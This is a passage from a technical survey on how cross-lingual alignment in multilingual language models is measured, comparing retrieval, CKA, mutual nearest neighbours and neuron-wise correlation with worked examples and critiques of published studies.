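Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020), in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, estimated the averages from Wikipedia sentences without translations. They searched among 3,000 sentences and averaged the accuracy over 30 pairs drawn from six languages. They also fitted a linear map from each language into the English space, using 500 to 3,000 separate parallel sentences per pair. XLM-R is a later multilingual encoder trained on more text.

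| Vectors | Raw | Centred | After a fitted linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, classification token | 0.639 | 0.684 | 0.915 |
| mBERT, mean pooling | 0.776 | 0.838 | 0.983 |
| mBERT fine-tuned for parsing, mean pooling | 0.314 | 0.564 | 0.906 |
| XLM-R, mean pooling | 0.883 | 0.923 | 0.996 |
| Word vectors without context, averaged | 0.113 | 0.496 | 0.650 |

Libovický and colleagues call the gain from centring dramatic, which fits the context-free word vectors better than it fits mBERT. Centring more than quadrupled the word vectors' accuracy and removed about 28% of mBERT's errors. The parsing row also shows that training on a grammatical task can move the representations of different languages apart, though a fitted map can undo most of that separation.

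If a constant shift were the only difference between languages, centring would also stop a classifier from identifying the language of a sentence. For context-free word vectors in 44 languages, centring cut the classifier's accuracy from 99.5% to 2.3%, the level of guessing. For mean-pooled mBERT vectors in 73 languages, it cut accuracy only from 96.0% to 85.3%. An earlier version of the study, *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?* (2019), reported 28.5% after centring, which suggested that a constant shift accounted for most of the difference between languages. The later figure of 85.3% indicates that mBERT keeps a good deal of language information that varies from sentence to sentence.

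The offset also affects what mBERT produces. Liu, Hsu and colleagues computed the average hidden state $R$ for each language at a given layer and shifted every state of an English sentence towards another language:

$$\hat{h} = h + \alpha\,(R_{\text{target}} - R_{\text{English}})$$

When they let the remaining layers run, the model predicted tokens in the target language, many of them translations of the English words. A larger $\alpha$ converted more tokens to the target language, and a negative $\alpha$ kept the output in English. They describe the quality as unacceptable for translation, and their samples with Chinese as the target mix the two languages. Still, using the same vector for every sentence was enough to change the output language. *It's not Greek to mBERT* (2020) uses the same subtraction and addition to translate single words, and reports that it works best between related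 languages, such as Arabic and Hebrew, or French, Spanish and Italian.

### Three procedures under one name

Papers use "retrieval accuracy" for experiments that test different claims. For mBERT, both 78% and 98% are correct, but researchers got the 98% using a map they had fitted to translations.

**Retrieval on raw states** directly tests whether a model places translations near one another. mBERT and XLM-R trained without paired translations, so their accuracies of 78% and 88% are evidence that a shared space can develop without them, though it takes a lot of text. Liu, Hsu and colleagues trained BERT models on 15 languages. With 200,000 sentences per language, the models were worse at finding word translations than GloVe and Word2Vec, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector. With a million sentences per language, BERT did much better than both in every language. Centring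 adds only one fitted vector per language, so accuracy after centring is still close to this direct test.

**Retrieval after a learned rotation** tests whether two sets of vectors have the same shape. Given parallel vectors as the columns of $X$ and $Y$, the best rotation (which may include a reflection) has an exact solution:

$$W^* = \arg\min_{W \text{ orthogonal}} \lVert WX - Y\rVert_F = UV^\top, \qquad U\Sigma V^\top = \text{SVD}(YX^\top)$$

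The best-fitting rotation comes from the singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into two rotations and a stretch. The solution drops the stretch. Wu, Conneau and colleagues fitted rotations of this kind between monolingual BERT models. Those models shared no parameters, so a good fit doesn't show that a single model represents different languages in the same way. Like a high CKA, it supports the claim that the two spaces have similar geometry.

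The unrestricted linear maps of Libovický and colleagues require even less of the vectors, because they can stretch some directions and erase others, including those that encode the language. A rise from 84% to 98% means that mBERT's states contain enough information to identify the translation, but not that the model itself aligns that information across languages.

For a model trained on translations, retrieval measures how well that training worked. LASER, a sentence encoder trained on millions of parallel sentences, finds the translation more than 95% of the time on the collection that Wu, Conneau and colleagues used. Since its training rewards giving translations similar vectors, this result is weak evidence about what a language model learns from ordinary text. It is still a useful ceiling for the other procedures, and it shows that their failures aren't due to faulty test sentences.

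### Results by layer

In mBERT and XLM-R, sentence retrieval works best at the eighth layer. For single words, *Multilingual Transformer Encoders* finds that mBERT does better in layers 8 to 10 than in the lower or last layers. The best layers even beat word vectors explicitly aligned across languages. Performance plausibly drops at the end because mBERT has to fill a gap in a French sentence with a French word, so its last layers need to keep "fleur" and "flower" apart.

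Decoder models, which write text from left to right, show a similar pattern. Ravisankar and colleagues measured alignment with English at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, its instruction-tuned version and Aya 23 8B, using the last token of each text. Alignment peaked in the middle layers. It was higher for languages that had a lot of training text or were close to English, such as Spanish and German, than for Hindi and Thai. Llama's accuracy on a reading-comprehension test followed the same order, at 80.3% in English, 72.0% in French and 55.4% in both Hindi and Thai.

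Kargaran and colleagues covered far more languages, using Wikimedia sentences in 204 combinations of language and script and 103 Bible verses in 1,401. Across nine models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo families, their retrieval score had an average correlation of 0.90 with benchmark accuracy in the same languages. Raw cosines predicted accuracy less well. The differences in accuracy between languages were large, with Llama 3.1 8B answering 88% of reading-comprehension questions correctly in English and an average of 57% in the other languages.

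That correlation doesn't show that alignment with English causes good performance. A model that has seen little text in a language will probably be poor at both representing its sentences and answering questions in it, whether or not the model uses representations shared with English. Low scores for low-resource languages are also harder to interpret than high ones, because the tokeniser tends to split their words into many pieces, which alone may make the pooled vector worse.

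### From a found translation to a single stored meaning

A translation can be the nearest vector for reasons that have little to do with meaning. For example, the French translation of "On 14 March, Nokia sold 3,200 phones in Oslo" contains the same date, company, number and city, and probably no other sentence in a collection of 3,000 does. A model could match the two from these strings alone, and Libovický and colleagues concede that keyword spotting could solve sentence retrieval. A harder test would add a French sentence with the same names and numbers in which Nokia bought the phones. Another check would run the search on the input embeddings, before any layer has processed the text, and count only the accuracy that the layers add.

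Pires, Schlinger and Garrette suggested that shared strings such as numbers and web addresses could also help a model connect its languages during training. Wu, Conneau and colleagues tested this by marking every word with its language, so that English and French had no token in common. Models trained this way still transferred tasks from English to other languages, losing 1.1 points on average in a test of logical inference, 2.4 in recognising names and 0.9 in parsing. This shows that a model can connect languages without shared strings, but such strings could still raise the retrieval scores of ordinary models, whose test sentences contain them.

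There is some evidence that mBERT's states capture more than shared keywords. Libovický and colleagues used them to match individual words within pairs of translated sentences, where most words are spelled differently in the two languages. For English and German, mBERT scored 0.767 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.759 for the better of two statistical tools trained on a million extra parallel sentences.

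The same vectors did badly when the differences in meaning were smaller. Libovický and colleagues tested whether the cosine between an English sentence and its machine translation into German predicted how much editing the translation needed. The correlation was 0.005 for centred mBERT vectors and 0.163 for the fitted map that retrieved 98% of translations. They note that the relation may not be linear, which would lower the correlation. Even so, vectors can be good enough to pick a translation out of 3,000 sentences on different subjects while missing much of what separates a correct translation from a flawed one.

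If the model stored each meaning once, a sentence and its translation would produce the same state, apart from some information about the language. Retrieval requires much less, since the translation only has to be closer to the original sentence than the other candidates are. A model with separate English and French representations that happened to lie in roughly corresponding places would also pass.

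A match also doesn't show that the model uses the alignment. Ravisankar and colleagues compared questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in both English and another language with those it got right only in English. Alignment was higher for the first group in 30 of 33 comparisons, though the difference was statistically significant in only eight. The comparisons aren't independent, because three versions of the measure cover the same questions. Rare words may also make a sentence hard both to align and to understand. Testing whether alignment affects the answer requires changing the hidden state, which Ravisankar and colleagues also did by patching English states into the other-language runs that had failed.

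## Mutual nearest neighbours and the level expected by chance

Retrieval works only if both sets of vectors lie in one space. The mutual kNN score doesn't require this, because it compares lists of neighbours found separately in each space. It can therefore compare two languages, two models of different widths, or a language model with an image model. Much of the evidence on how the score behaves comes from comparisons of images with text, in a debate started by Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024). *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposed that as networks grow, they converge towards one shared statistical model of reality, whatever their objective, training data or type of input.

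### Comparing two lists of neighbours

Take *N* items, each with a vector in space *X* and a vector in space *Y*. Let $\mathcal{N}^X_k(i)$ be the *k* other items nearest to item *i* in the first space, and $\mathcal{N}^Y_k(i)$ the *k* nearest in the second. The score is the average overlap:

$$\text{mutual kNN} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|\mathcal{N}^X_k(i)\cap \mathcal{N}^Y_k(i)|}{k}$$

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 Wikipedia images with their captions, and *k* = 10. For each image–caption pair, they found the ten images nearest to the image in a vision model and the ten captions nearest to the caption in a language model. They then counted how many pairs appeared in both lists, without comparing any image vector with a caption vector.

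The score depends only on which neighbours are in the lists, not on their order or distances. Huh and colleagues preferred it to CKA, which had shown only a very weak trend in their first attempts. They argued that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. That is reasonable, but they chose the score after seeing the weaker result from CKA.

Their main finding was that better language models agreed more with vision models. The highest score was 0.16, so on average 1.6 of the ten neighbours matched. They left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

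The list of metrics in the appendix to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* describes the score as intersection over union, but the formula divides the number of shared neighbours by *k*. With 1.6 shared neighbours out of 18.4 distinct ones, intersection over union would be only 0.09. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "mutual nearest neighbours" differently, for two vectors from different sets that are each among the other's nearest, as in the filter for retrieved translations.

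### The level expected by chance

Suppose the two spaces have nothing to do with each other. Item *i* has *k* neighbours in the first space, out of *N* − 1 candidates. Each of its neighbours in the second space is then a random candidate, with a probability of *k*/(*N* − 1) of being on the first list. The expected score is therefore

$$\text{chance} = \frac{k}{N-1}$$

For *k* = 10 and *N* = 1,024 this is 10/1,023, or just under 1%. About nine items in ten would share no neighbour at all. The chance level depends strongly on both numbers:

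| Neighbours *k* | 100 items | 1,024 items | 10,000 items | 1,000,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 10 | 0.101 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| 50 | 0.505 | 0.049 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |

Unrelated vectors therefore score about 0.5 with 50 neighbours among 100 items. When *k* = *N* − 1, both lists contain every other item, so the score is always 1.

The chance level for mutual nearest neighbours, unlike that of CKA, doesn't depend on the model's width or on how many dimensions a layer effectively uses. It is therefore the same for wide and narrow models, and for the early and late layers of one model.

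### Shuffling the pairs

The formula gives the average for unrelated spaces, but a researcher also needs to know how far a score can stray from it by luck. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, use a permutation test, which works for any similarity index:

1. Compute the score *s* for the true pairs.
2. Shuffle the captions, so that each image is next to a random caption, and compute the score again. The vectors don't change, so any similarity that remains is due to chance.
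3. Repeat the shuffle, say 200 times.
4. Sort the 201 scores, including the true one, and take the 191st from the bottom as the threshold *c*. At most ten scores can then lie above it, which corresponds to a 5% significance level.
5. Rescale the true score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score stays 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-c}{1-c},\, 0\right)$$

For example, calibration lowers a mutual kNN score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.012 only to 0.15, but it lowers a CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.55 to 0.11.

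A second correction deals with the choice of layers. Nobody knows in advance which layer of a language model matches which layer of a vision model, so Huh and colleagues compared all pairs of layers and reported the best score. The best of many scores is high even if none of the layers are related. With 20 independent pairs and a 5% threshold each, the probability that at least one passes by chance is 64%. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which reduces the problem, but deeper models still have more pairs of layers and so more chances of a high score.

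To correct for picking the best layer pair, Gröger and colleagues apply one shuffle to all layers at once, compute the score for every layer pair and keep the highest. Repeating this gives a distribution of best scores to compare with the best score from the unshuffled data. They tested the procedure on layers of random numbers. The best raw CKA rose as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128, while the corrected value stayed level. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then picking the best still gave inflated scores.

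They then repeated the comparison of images and captions with 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the ranking of the language models by ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how well one set of vectors fits the other after a rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for mutual kNN it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are near each other, and that the evidence for convergence of the overall geometry is mostly an effect of model size.

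### A correction that can overshoot

The correction may be partly responsible for the collapse of the CKA trend. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the chance level of CKA differs between layers. The correction subtracts the highest chance level from the best true score, but the two can come from different layer pairs.

In an invented example, a small model's best layer pair scores 0.50 and a larger model's scores 0.60, both with a chance level of 0.10. Another layer pair in the small model has a chance level of 0.20, and another in the larger model has a chance level of 0.45. If each model's threshold is based on its highest chance level, the calibrated scores of the best pairs are 0.38 for the small model and 0.27 for the larger one. The larger model now looks less aligned, although its best layers are more aligned than the small model's.

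Shi and colleagues measured the trend as the rank correlation between CKA and the size of the language model, averaged over 17 vision models:

| Language models | Sizes (parameters) | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56–7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7–30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3–13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07–6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

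The trend remained in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. At fixed layers, either halfway through the model or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. Mutual kNN and debiased CKA, which have the same chance level at every layer, changed by at most 0.06. Shi and colleagues therefore consider it an open question whether the overall geometry converges.

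Their explanation is incomplete. They predicted that the trend on LLaMA-1 would keep its sign when they calibrated each layer pair before taking the maximum, but it fell to −0.88. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA also have only three sizes each, so no trend in these families could reach statistical significance.

A more serious problem for mutual kNN is how the vectors are prepared. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme values before scaling each vector to length one, because transformers have outlier dimensions. When Shi and colleagues scaled the vectors without the cutoff, for BLOOMZ at middle depth, the trend in mutual kNN changed from 0.84 to −0.92 and the trend in CKA from 0.70 to −1.00. A permutation test cannot correct this, because the cutoff changes which items count as neighbours, and the scores can be well above the shuffled level with or without it.

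### From a thousand items to fifteen million

The score for a fixed *k* depends on the size of the collection. Suppose two models sort items into the same 100 topics but arrange the items within each topic in unrelated ways. With 1,100 items, each shares its topic with exactly ten others. Both models list these ten as its nearest neighbours, so the score for *k* = 10 is 1. With 110,000 items, each shares its topic with 1,099 others, and the two lists of ten are random draws from them. The score falls to 10/1,099, or 0.009, although neither model has changed. Raising *k* to 1,099 brings the score back to 1.

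Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on real models in *Back into Plato's Cave*. They kept the 1,024 image–caption pairs as queries and enlarged the gallery, the collection they searched for neighbours, to a million pairs and then to 15 million. The score between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for *k* = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for *k* = 1. When they let *k* grow to 1% of the gallery, the score was stable.

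These low scores are still far above chance, which is below one in a million for *k* = 10 and 15 million items. But Koepke and colleagues point out that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so a score of about 1% shows only partial agreement. Scores also do not always fall this low, as two models of the same type, such as OpenLLaMA-3B and OpenLLaMA-13B, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger galleries.

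With a million items and *k* = 10, better language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2, but they did again when *k* was 1% of the gallery. Koepke and colleagues infer that the original result concerns broad categories. They say the same about the "local" agreement that Gröger and colleagues found, since ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1% of the gallery.

Shi and colleagues measured the same dependence on gallery size with another collection of images. As the number of images rose from 256 to 16,384, the median score between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. It fell more slowly between two vision models and hardly at all between copies of one small language model trained from different random starting points. They attribute the fall at least partly to the change of scale. This is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' reading, because a change of scale lowers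 the score only if the two models disagree more about small distances than about large ones. The ratio *k*/*N* is the useful number for comparing studies. At the same ratio, scores for *k* = 10 and *k* = 100 differed by no more than 4%, though scores for *k* = 1 differed by up to 19%.

A larger gallery also exposes a problem with one-to-one pairing, since an image can have many correct captions. Koepke and colleagues added up to 11 generated captions per image, or 12 generated images per caption, and counted a match if a neighbour belonged to the right source item. The mutual kNN score still fell, because one space had become more crowded than the other.

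### Structure or distances?

Mutual kNN is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them, so a difference between their results could come from either property. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two properties in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* by using a global measure that also ignores distances. They built a minimum spanning tree in each space, which is the shortest set of links that joins all the items into one network, and counted the links the two trees shared.

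They used the same 1,024 pairs and 204 model combinations, with 500 shuffles and the correction for layer choice. All 204 combinations exceeded chance on both measures, and agreement generally grew with model size. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968.

They then gave each shared neighbour or link a weight that depends on how well its length agrees in the two spaces:

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde{d}_X - \log \tilde{d}_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

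Here $\tilde{d}$ is a distance divided by the 90th percentile of all distances in its space, and a smaller $\tau$ makes the weighting stricter. For distances of 0.50 and 0.55, the weight is 0.91 at $\tau$ = 1, 0.39 at $\tau$ = 0.1 and nearly zero at $\tau$ = 0.01. Weighting with $\tau$ = 0.1 reduced the local score to 39.2% of its unweighted value and the global score to 34.9%.

The score was certain to fall somewhat, because a stricter weight can only lower it. The trend with model size also flattened at both scales, which is more informative. You et al. conclude that models converge on structure, both locally and globally, and much less on distances.

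The claim about distances has better support than the claim about global structure. A minimum spanning tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, since that is the shortest way to connect the item to the rest. Shi and colleagues found that these links make up about 88% of those shared by the vision and language trees, so the tree score mostly repeats the mutual kNN score for *k* = 1. The trees also shared more of the other links than expected by chance in nearly all model pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this overlap increases with model size.

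### Two languages in one model

These experiments compare different models, but the method requires only paired items. To compare two languages within one model, the items would be parallel sentences, and the two spaces would be, for example, their English and French vectors at one layer.

The chance level and the shuffle work the same way for translations as for captions. The warning about gallery size also applies. A test on 100 sentences with *k* = 10 has a chance level of 10% and compares neighbourhoods that each cover a tenth of the collection, so it can't detect fine differences in meaning. The correction for layer choice applies whenever a researcher reports the best layer, even if each layer is only compared with itself. Unlike with CKA, the chance level is the same at every layer, so a rise in the score towards the middle layers can't come from a changing baseline.

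A score of 0.16 may be high for images and captions but low for English and French sentences in the same network, so the scores from the image experiments are not suitable reference points here. Better ones would be the score between English sentences and their English paraphrases, as an upper limit, and the score between two monolingual models, as a measure of what the texts alone produce.

Like CKA, the score can be perfect even if retrieval of translations fails completely. A high score is evidence that items have the same neighbours in both languages, but not that translations lie close together.

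Once vectors are scaled to length one, a large constant component shared by all French vectors can change which sentences are neighbours. Take three items at (1, 0), (3, 0) and (1, 1). By cosine similarity, the second is nearest to the first. After adding (0, 10) to all three, the third is nearest. If the original vectors were English and the shifted ones French, the two languages would have different neighbours only because of the offset. Subtracting each language's average vector before scaling removes this effect.

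As with CKA, a free shuffle breaks matches in names, numbers and sentence length as well as meaning. Parallel collections also often take several sentences from one article, and these may be each other's neighbours because they share a subject. Gröger and colleagues note that their test assumes interchangeable items, so grouped data need a restricted shuffle. If translations were shuffled only within each article, the baseline would include agreement due to shared subjects, and any score above it would have to come from finer distinctions between sentences in the same article.

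## How tools reach opposite verdicts on the same model

Four words in two languages are enough to make CKA, the mutual kNN score and cross-lingual retrieval contradict one another. In this invented example, the English vectors are dog (2, 1), cat (2, −1), car (−2, 1) and bus (−2, −1), so the first number separates animals from vehicles. The French vectors are copies of these, altered in one of three ways:

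- The shifted version adds (10, 0) to every French vector.
- The rotated version turns every French vector by 90 degrees, so that (*x*, *y*) becomes (−*y*, *x*).
- In the version with private dimensions, each language keeps its two numbers and gains a dimension of its own, which is zero in the other language. For dog, cat, car and bus, the new numbers are 10, −10, −10, 10 in English and 10, −10, 10, −10 in French.

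| French vectors | CKA | Mutual kNN (*k* = 1) | Cosine retrieval | Retrieval after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 1 | 1 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Rotated | 1 | 1 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| With private dimensions | 0.012 | 0 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

CKA ignores the shift because it first subtracts each language's average vector. The mutual kNN score, computed here from straight-line distances, also stays at 1 because the shift doesn't change the distances between French vectors. With uncentred cosine similarity, the mutual kNN score would be 0, because the shift changes which French words are neighbours. The shift also affects retrieval, which compares English vectors directly with French ones. All the French vectors now lie within about 7 degrees of the horizontal axis, while the English "dog" points 27 degrees above it. "Dog" therefore retrieves the French word for car, at 7 degrees, instead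 of the word for dog, at 5. "Cat" retrieves the French word for bus in the same way. The two English vehicle words are matched with their translations, but with a cosine of −0.83, and only because the other French vectors are even further away in direction.

Rotation doesn't change the distances within French, so CKA and the mutual kNN score are again perfect. But the French "dog" is now at (−1, 2), at right angles to the English "dog", while the French "cat" at (1, 2) has a cosine of 0.8 with the English "dog". Centring doesn't help because both averages are already zero. Only a fitted rotation would realign the translations.

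In the version with private dimensions, those dimensions carry 95% of the variance. They place "dog" beside "bus" in English and beside "car" in French, so the two languages have different neighbours and almost unrelated similarity tables. Retrieval multiplies each private number by the other language's zero, which leaves only the two shared numbers. It therefore matches "dog" to its translation, but narrowly, with a cosine of 0.048 against 0.029 for the French "cat". The English "dog" has a cosine of 0.90 with the English "bus", and a search that included English words would fail for all four words.

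### Do mBERT's languages converge or diverge?

An early dispute of this kind concerned mBERT. In *BERT is Not an Interlingua and the Bias of Tokenization*, Singh, McCann and colleagues (2019) gave the model the same 15,000 examples from XNLI, a test of logical inference, in 28 languages, using Google Translate for 14 of them. They compared the classification token's vectors across languages at each layer with PWCCA, a weighted variant of CCA. Similarity was highest near the input, fell steadily with depth and rose again only in the last layer. The trend persisted after further training on XNLI. They concluded that mBERT partitions its representation space by language instead of using a common one.

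Muller and colleagues applied CKA to mean-pooled sentences and found that similarity rose until layer 5. Their study also used different data, so the two results are hard to compare directly.

Del and Fishel (2021), in *Similarity of Sentence Representations in Multilingual LMs*, reproduced both patterns on the same data, 10,000 sentence pairs between English and each of Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, Polish and French. They paired each way of making a sentence vector with each of three similarity indices. In the table, "converge" means that similarity between languages rises towards the middle layers.

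| Sentence vector | PWCCA | SVCCA | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification token | diverge | converge | converge |
| Mean pooling | converge, less clearly | converge | converge |

A year later, Del and Fishel (2022), in *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited*, explained this result in two ways. In their review of earlier work they attributed the conflict to pooling, but they later wrote that changing the index from PWCCA to SVCCA or CKA was enough to remove it. The table shows that changing either the pooling or the index removes the divergence. PWCCA with mean pooling shows convergence, and so does CKA with the classification token. Neither choice causes the divergence alone, since it appears in only one of the six cells, where PWCCA is combined with the classification token, as Singh and colleagues did.

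Other tests by Del and Fishel suggest why the classification token is a poor basis for the claim. The token starts from the same vector in every sentence, and in layers 0 to 4 its cosine similarity was close to 1 both between a sentence and its translation and between unrelated sentences. When they used it to search 10,000 candidates for the translation, accuracy was almost zero in those layers and about 0.3 below that of mean pooling in later ones. The high early similarity that Singh and colleagues measured may therefore come from vectors that contain hardly anything about the sentence. They had interpreted it as evidence that a shared vocabulary of word pieces can span many languages.

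Nobody has shown why this produces a downward curve with PWCCA in particular. One possible explanation is that CCA methods ignore the size of variations, so tiny differences between early classification tokens, perhaps due to sentence length, could correlate strongly across languages and raise the score at the start of the curve.

Del and Fishel recommend mean pooling with SVCCA or CKA because it agrees best with studies of mBERT's behaviour. That is a sensible way to choose an index, but the index then can't independently confirm those studies. Retrieval gives better support for convergence because it uses no similarity index, and it also works best in mBERT's upper middle layers.

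Both sides found that related languages have more similar representations. Singh and colleagues grouped the 28 languages by similarity and obtained a tree close to the linguists' families, which they took as a sign of a partitioned space. Using CKA and mean pooling on all 378 pairs of the same languages, Del and Fishel also found Estonian beside Finnish and Latvian beside Lithuanian, while a few languages, mainly Hindi and Urdu, lay far from the rest. But a clustering algorithm produces a tree from any table of similarities, whether they range from 0.1 to 0.9 or from 0.80 to 0.85. The tree therefore shows that related languages are relatively more similar, but not how large the differences between languages are.

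### A model with a CKA of zero that still transfers

Del and Fishel's 2022 study also includes a case where CKA with mean pooling, the combination they had preferred in 2021, gave a misleading result. They trained three models the size of the smallest XLM-R on 50 million sentences in English, French, Estonian and Bulgarian. The models differed only in where each layer normalises its vectors. One normalises after each addition to the running sum, another before each addition, and the third, Normformer, before each addition and at several other points inside the layer.

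They fine-tuned each model on XNLI in English and tested it in other languages. Normformer scored 79% in English, 72% in French and 71% in Bulgarian. Its two sibling models scored 79% and 81% in English and 70% and 72% in Bulgarian, and both scored 72% in French, so the change in normalisation did not visibly harm transfer.

CKA between English sentences and their translations was fairly high at every layer of the two sibling models. In Normformer it rose through the first layers, then dropped to about zero and stayed there from layer 6 to layer 12. A second Normformer, trained from a different random start, gave the same curve. Yet in those layers, the French translation was the nearest of 10,000 candidates for more than 50% of English sentences. PWCCA and SVCCA gave scores of about 0.5 to 0.8.

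The version of the opening example with private dimensions behaves the same way. A few directions with very large variance, arranged differently in each language, would make CKA's denominator large and its numerator small, but retrieval would still work through the directions the languages share. PWCCA and SVCCA don't weight directions by their variance as CKA does, so a few large ones can't determine the score. Del and Fishel similarly suggest that the dominant directions within each language inflate the denominator, but they didn't test this. Removing the largest principal components one at a time and recomputing CKA would be a direct check.

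Retrieval in the middle layers is better evidence than transfer that CKA missed something. After training on XNLI, CKA was near zero only in layers 6 to 11. It detected similarity in the final classification vector, which the classifier uses, so transfer is to be expected.

### Comparing neuron by neuron

Del and Fishel proposed an index of their own, average neuron-wise correlation (ANC). A neuron here is one of the *d* numbers in a hidden state. Let $x_j$ be the list of values that neuron *j* takes over the English sentences and $y_j$ the list for their translations. The index averages the size of the correlation over all neurons:

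$$\text{ANC} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left|\text{corr}(x_j, y_j)\right|$$

ANC assumes that neuron 17 has the same function in French as in English. CKA and CCA don't, so they are suited to comparing different networks, where neuron 17 in one has no particular relation to neuron 17 in the other. Del and Fishel argue that the assumption is natural within one network. A classifier trained on English attaches a fixed weight to each neuron, and it can work on French only if the French values behave similarly.

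In the opening example, ANC is 1 for the shifted version and 0 for the rotated one, where it gives the opposite answer to CKA. In the version with private dimensions, two of the four neurons match perfectly, so ANC is 0.5 if a neuron that never varies in one language counts as zero. This is much higher than the CKA score because ANC counts every neuron equally, however much it varies.

On Normformer, ANC showed similarity through the deeper layers as well. It also showed the expected rise and later decline in mBERT and XLM-R, peaking at about 0.7. The same pattern appeared in versions of XLM-R from 270 million to 10.7 billion parameters, and in XGLM, a family of multilingual models that generate text from left to right.

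Taking the absolute value of each correlation fits the argument for ANC badly. Del and Fishel do it because a later layer can turn a negative correlation into a positive one by using a negative weight. But a classifier trained on English applies the same weight to French, so a neuron that rises in English exactly when it falls in French would push the classifier's French predictions the wrong way, although ANC counts that neuron as perfectly aligned. Correlation also ignores each neuron's mean and scale, which affect a fixed classifier's output. A version of ANC without the absolute value would be closer to its purpose.

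Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, compared CKA and ANC on 21 models from five families, using 1,012 sentences in ten languages. To measure cross-lingual transfer, they fine-tuned each model on five tasks in English and tested it in the other languages. Across the models, the rank correlation with transfer was 0.84 for ANC and only 0.14 for CKA. Both measures used the same mean-pooled vectors, so pooling can't explain the gap.

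That result supports using ANC to rank models from different families, but not different sizes of model within a family. When Holmström and colleagues shuffled transfer scores only within families, the association between ANC and transfer was not statistically significant (p = 0.40). ANC may therefore reflect differences between families, such as Qwen3 and OPT, which was trained almost entirely on English. Five families is also a small sample.

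They attribute CKA's weak result to anisotropy. Hidden states often crowd into a narrow cone, where any two have a cosine similarity near 1, and in their view this shared direction inflates CKA. But CKA subtracts the average vector, which removes any part of the cone that comes from a constant shift. Two other explanations are more plausible. A few high-variance directions may dominate CKA, as has been proposed for Normformer. The chance level may also be raised if they used the standard estimator, because 1,012 sentences are few for a wide model.

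### Three tools on one hidden state

In the most direct comparison of tools for latent language, Bayazit and colleagues applied the logit lens, the tuned lens and a model of activation clusters to the same hidden states, in up to 12 models and 27 languages.

Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, had introduced the cluster method as an alternative to the logit lens. It fits one bell-shaped cloud of points, a Gaussian, to the states that text in each language produces at a layer, after reducing the states to their main principal components. With equal prior weight for every language, the estimate for a new state $\tilde h$ is the density of one cloud at that point divided by the sum over all clouds:

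$$q(\ell) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\tilde h;\, \mu_\ell, \Sigma_\ell)}{\sum_{\ell'}\mathcal{N}(\tilde h;\, \mu_{\ell'}, \Sigma_{\ell'})}$$

Here $\mu_\ell$ is the centre of the cloud for language ℓ and $\Sigma_\ell$ is its spread. For example, if English is centred at 0 and French at 4 in one dimension, both with a standard deviation of 1, a state at 3 has a 98% probability of being French. A state at 100 has a probability of nearly 100%, although it is far from both centres.

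Shani and Basirat applied it to two small multilingual models, mGPT and BLOOM, with nine languages, and found little sign that a single language dominates. In the middle layers of one model, 43% to 64% of the tokens of each language other than Hindi fell in that language's own cloud. Many of the rest fell in Hindi's cloud, including 35% of Czech tokens and 33% of Icelandic ones, while about 2% fell in English's. Shani and Basirat call the drift to Hindi slight and suggest that script, punctuation or the training data may cause it. It could also be a statistical effect, since points far from every centre tend to be assigned to a widely spread cloud.

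Bayazit and colleagues used four estimators:

| Estimator | What it does | Where they used it |
|---|---|---|
| First tokens of known answers | adds up the lens probabilities of all tokens that could begin the right word in each language | copying, cloze and translation |
| Greedy continuation | writes a short text from a middle layer with the most probable tokens and identifies its language automatically | open text |
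| Sampled continuation | does the same with five random samples, drawing only from the likeliest tokens that together hold 90% of the probability | open text |
| Activation clusters | compares the state with a cloud for each language | open text |

They fitted the clouds on at most 100 sentences per language. For the open-text estimators, they read five positions, starting at the midpoint of the prompt. They fitted the tuned lens on equal amounts of web text from 27 languages. Most of that text was not in English, so the objection that the fitting may erase an English step fully applies.

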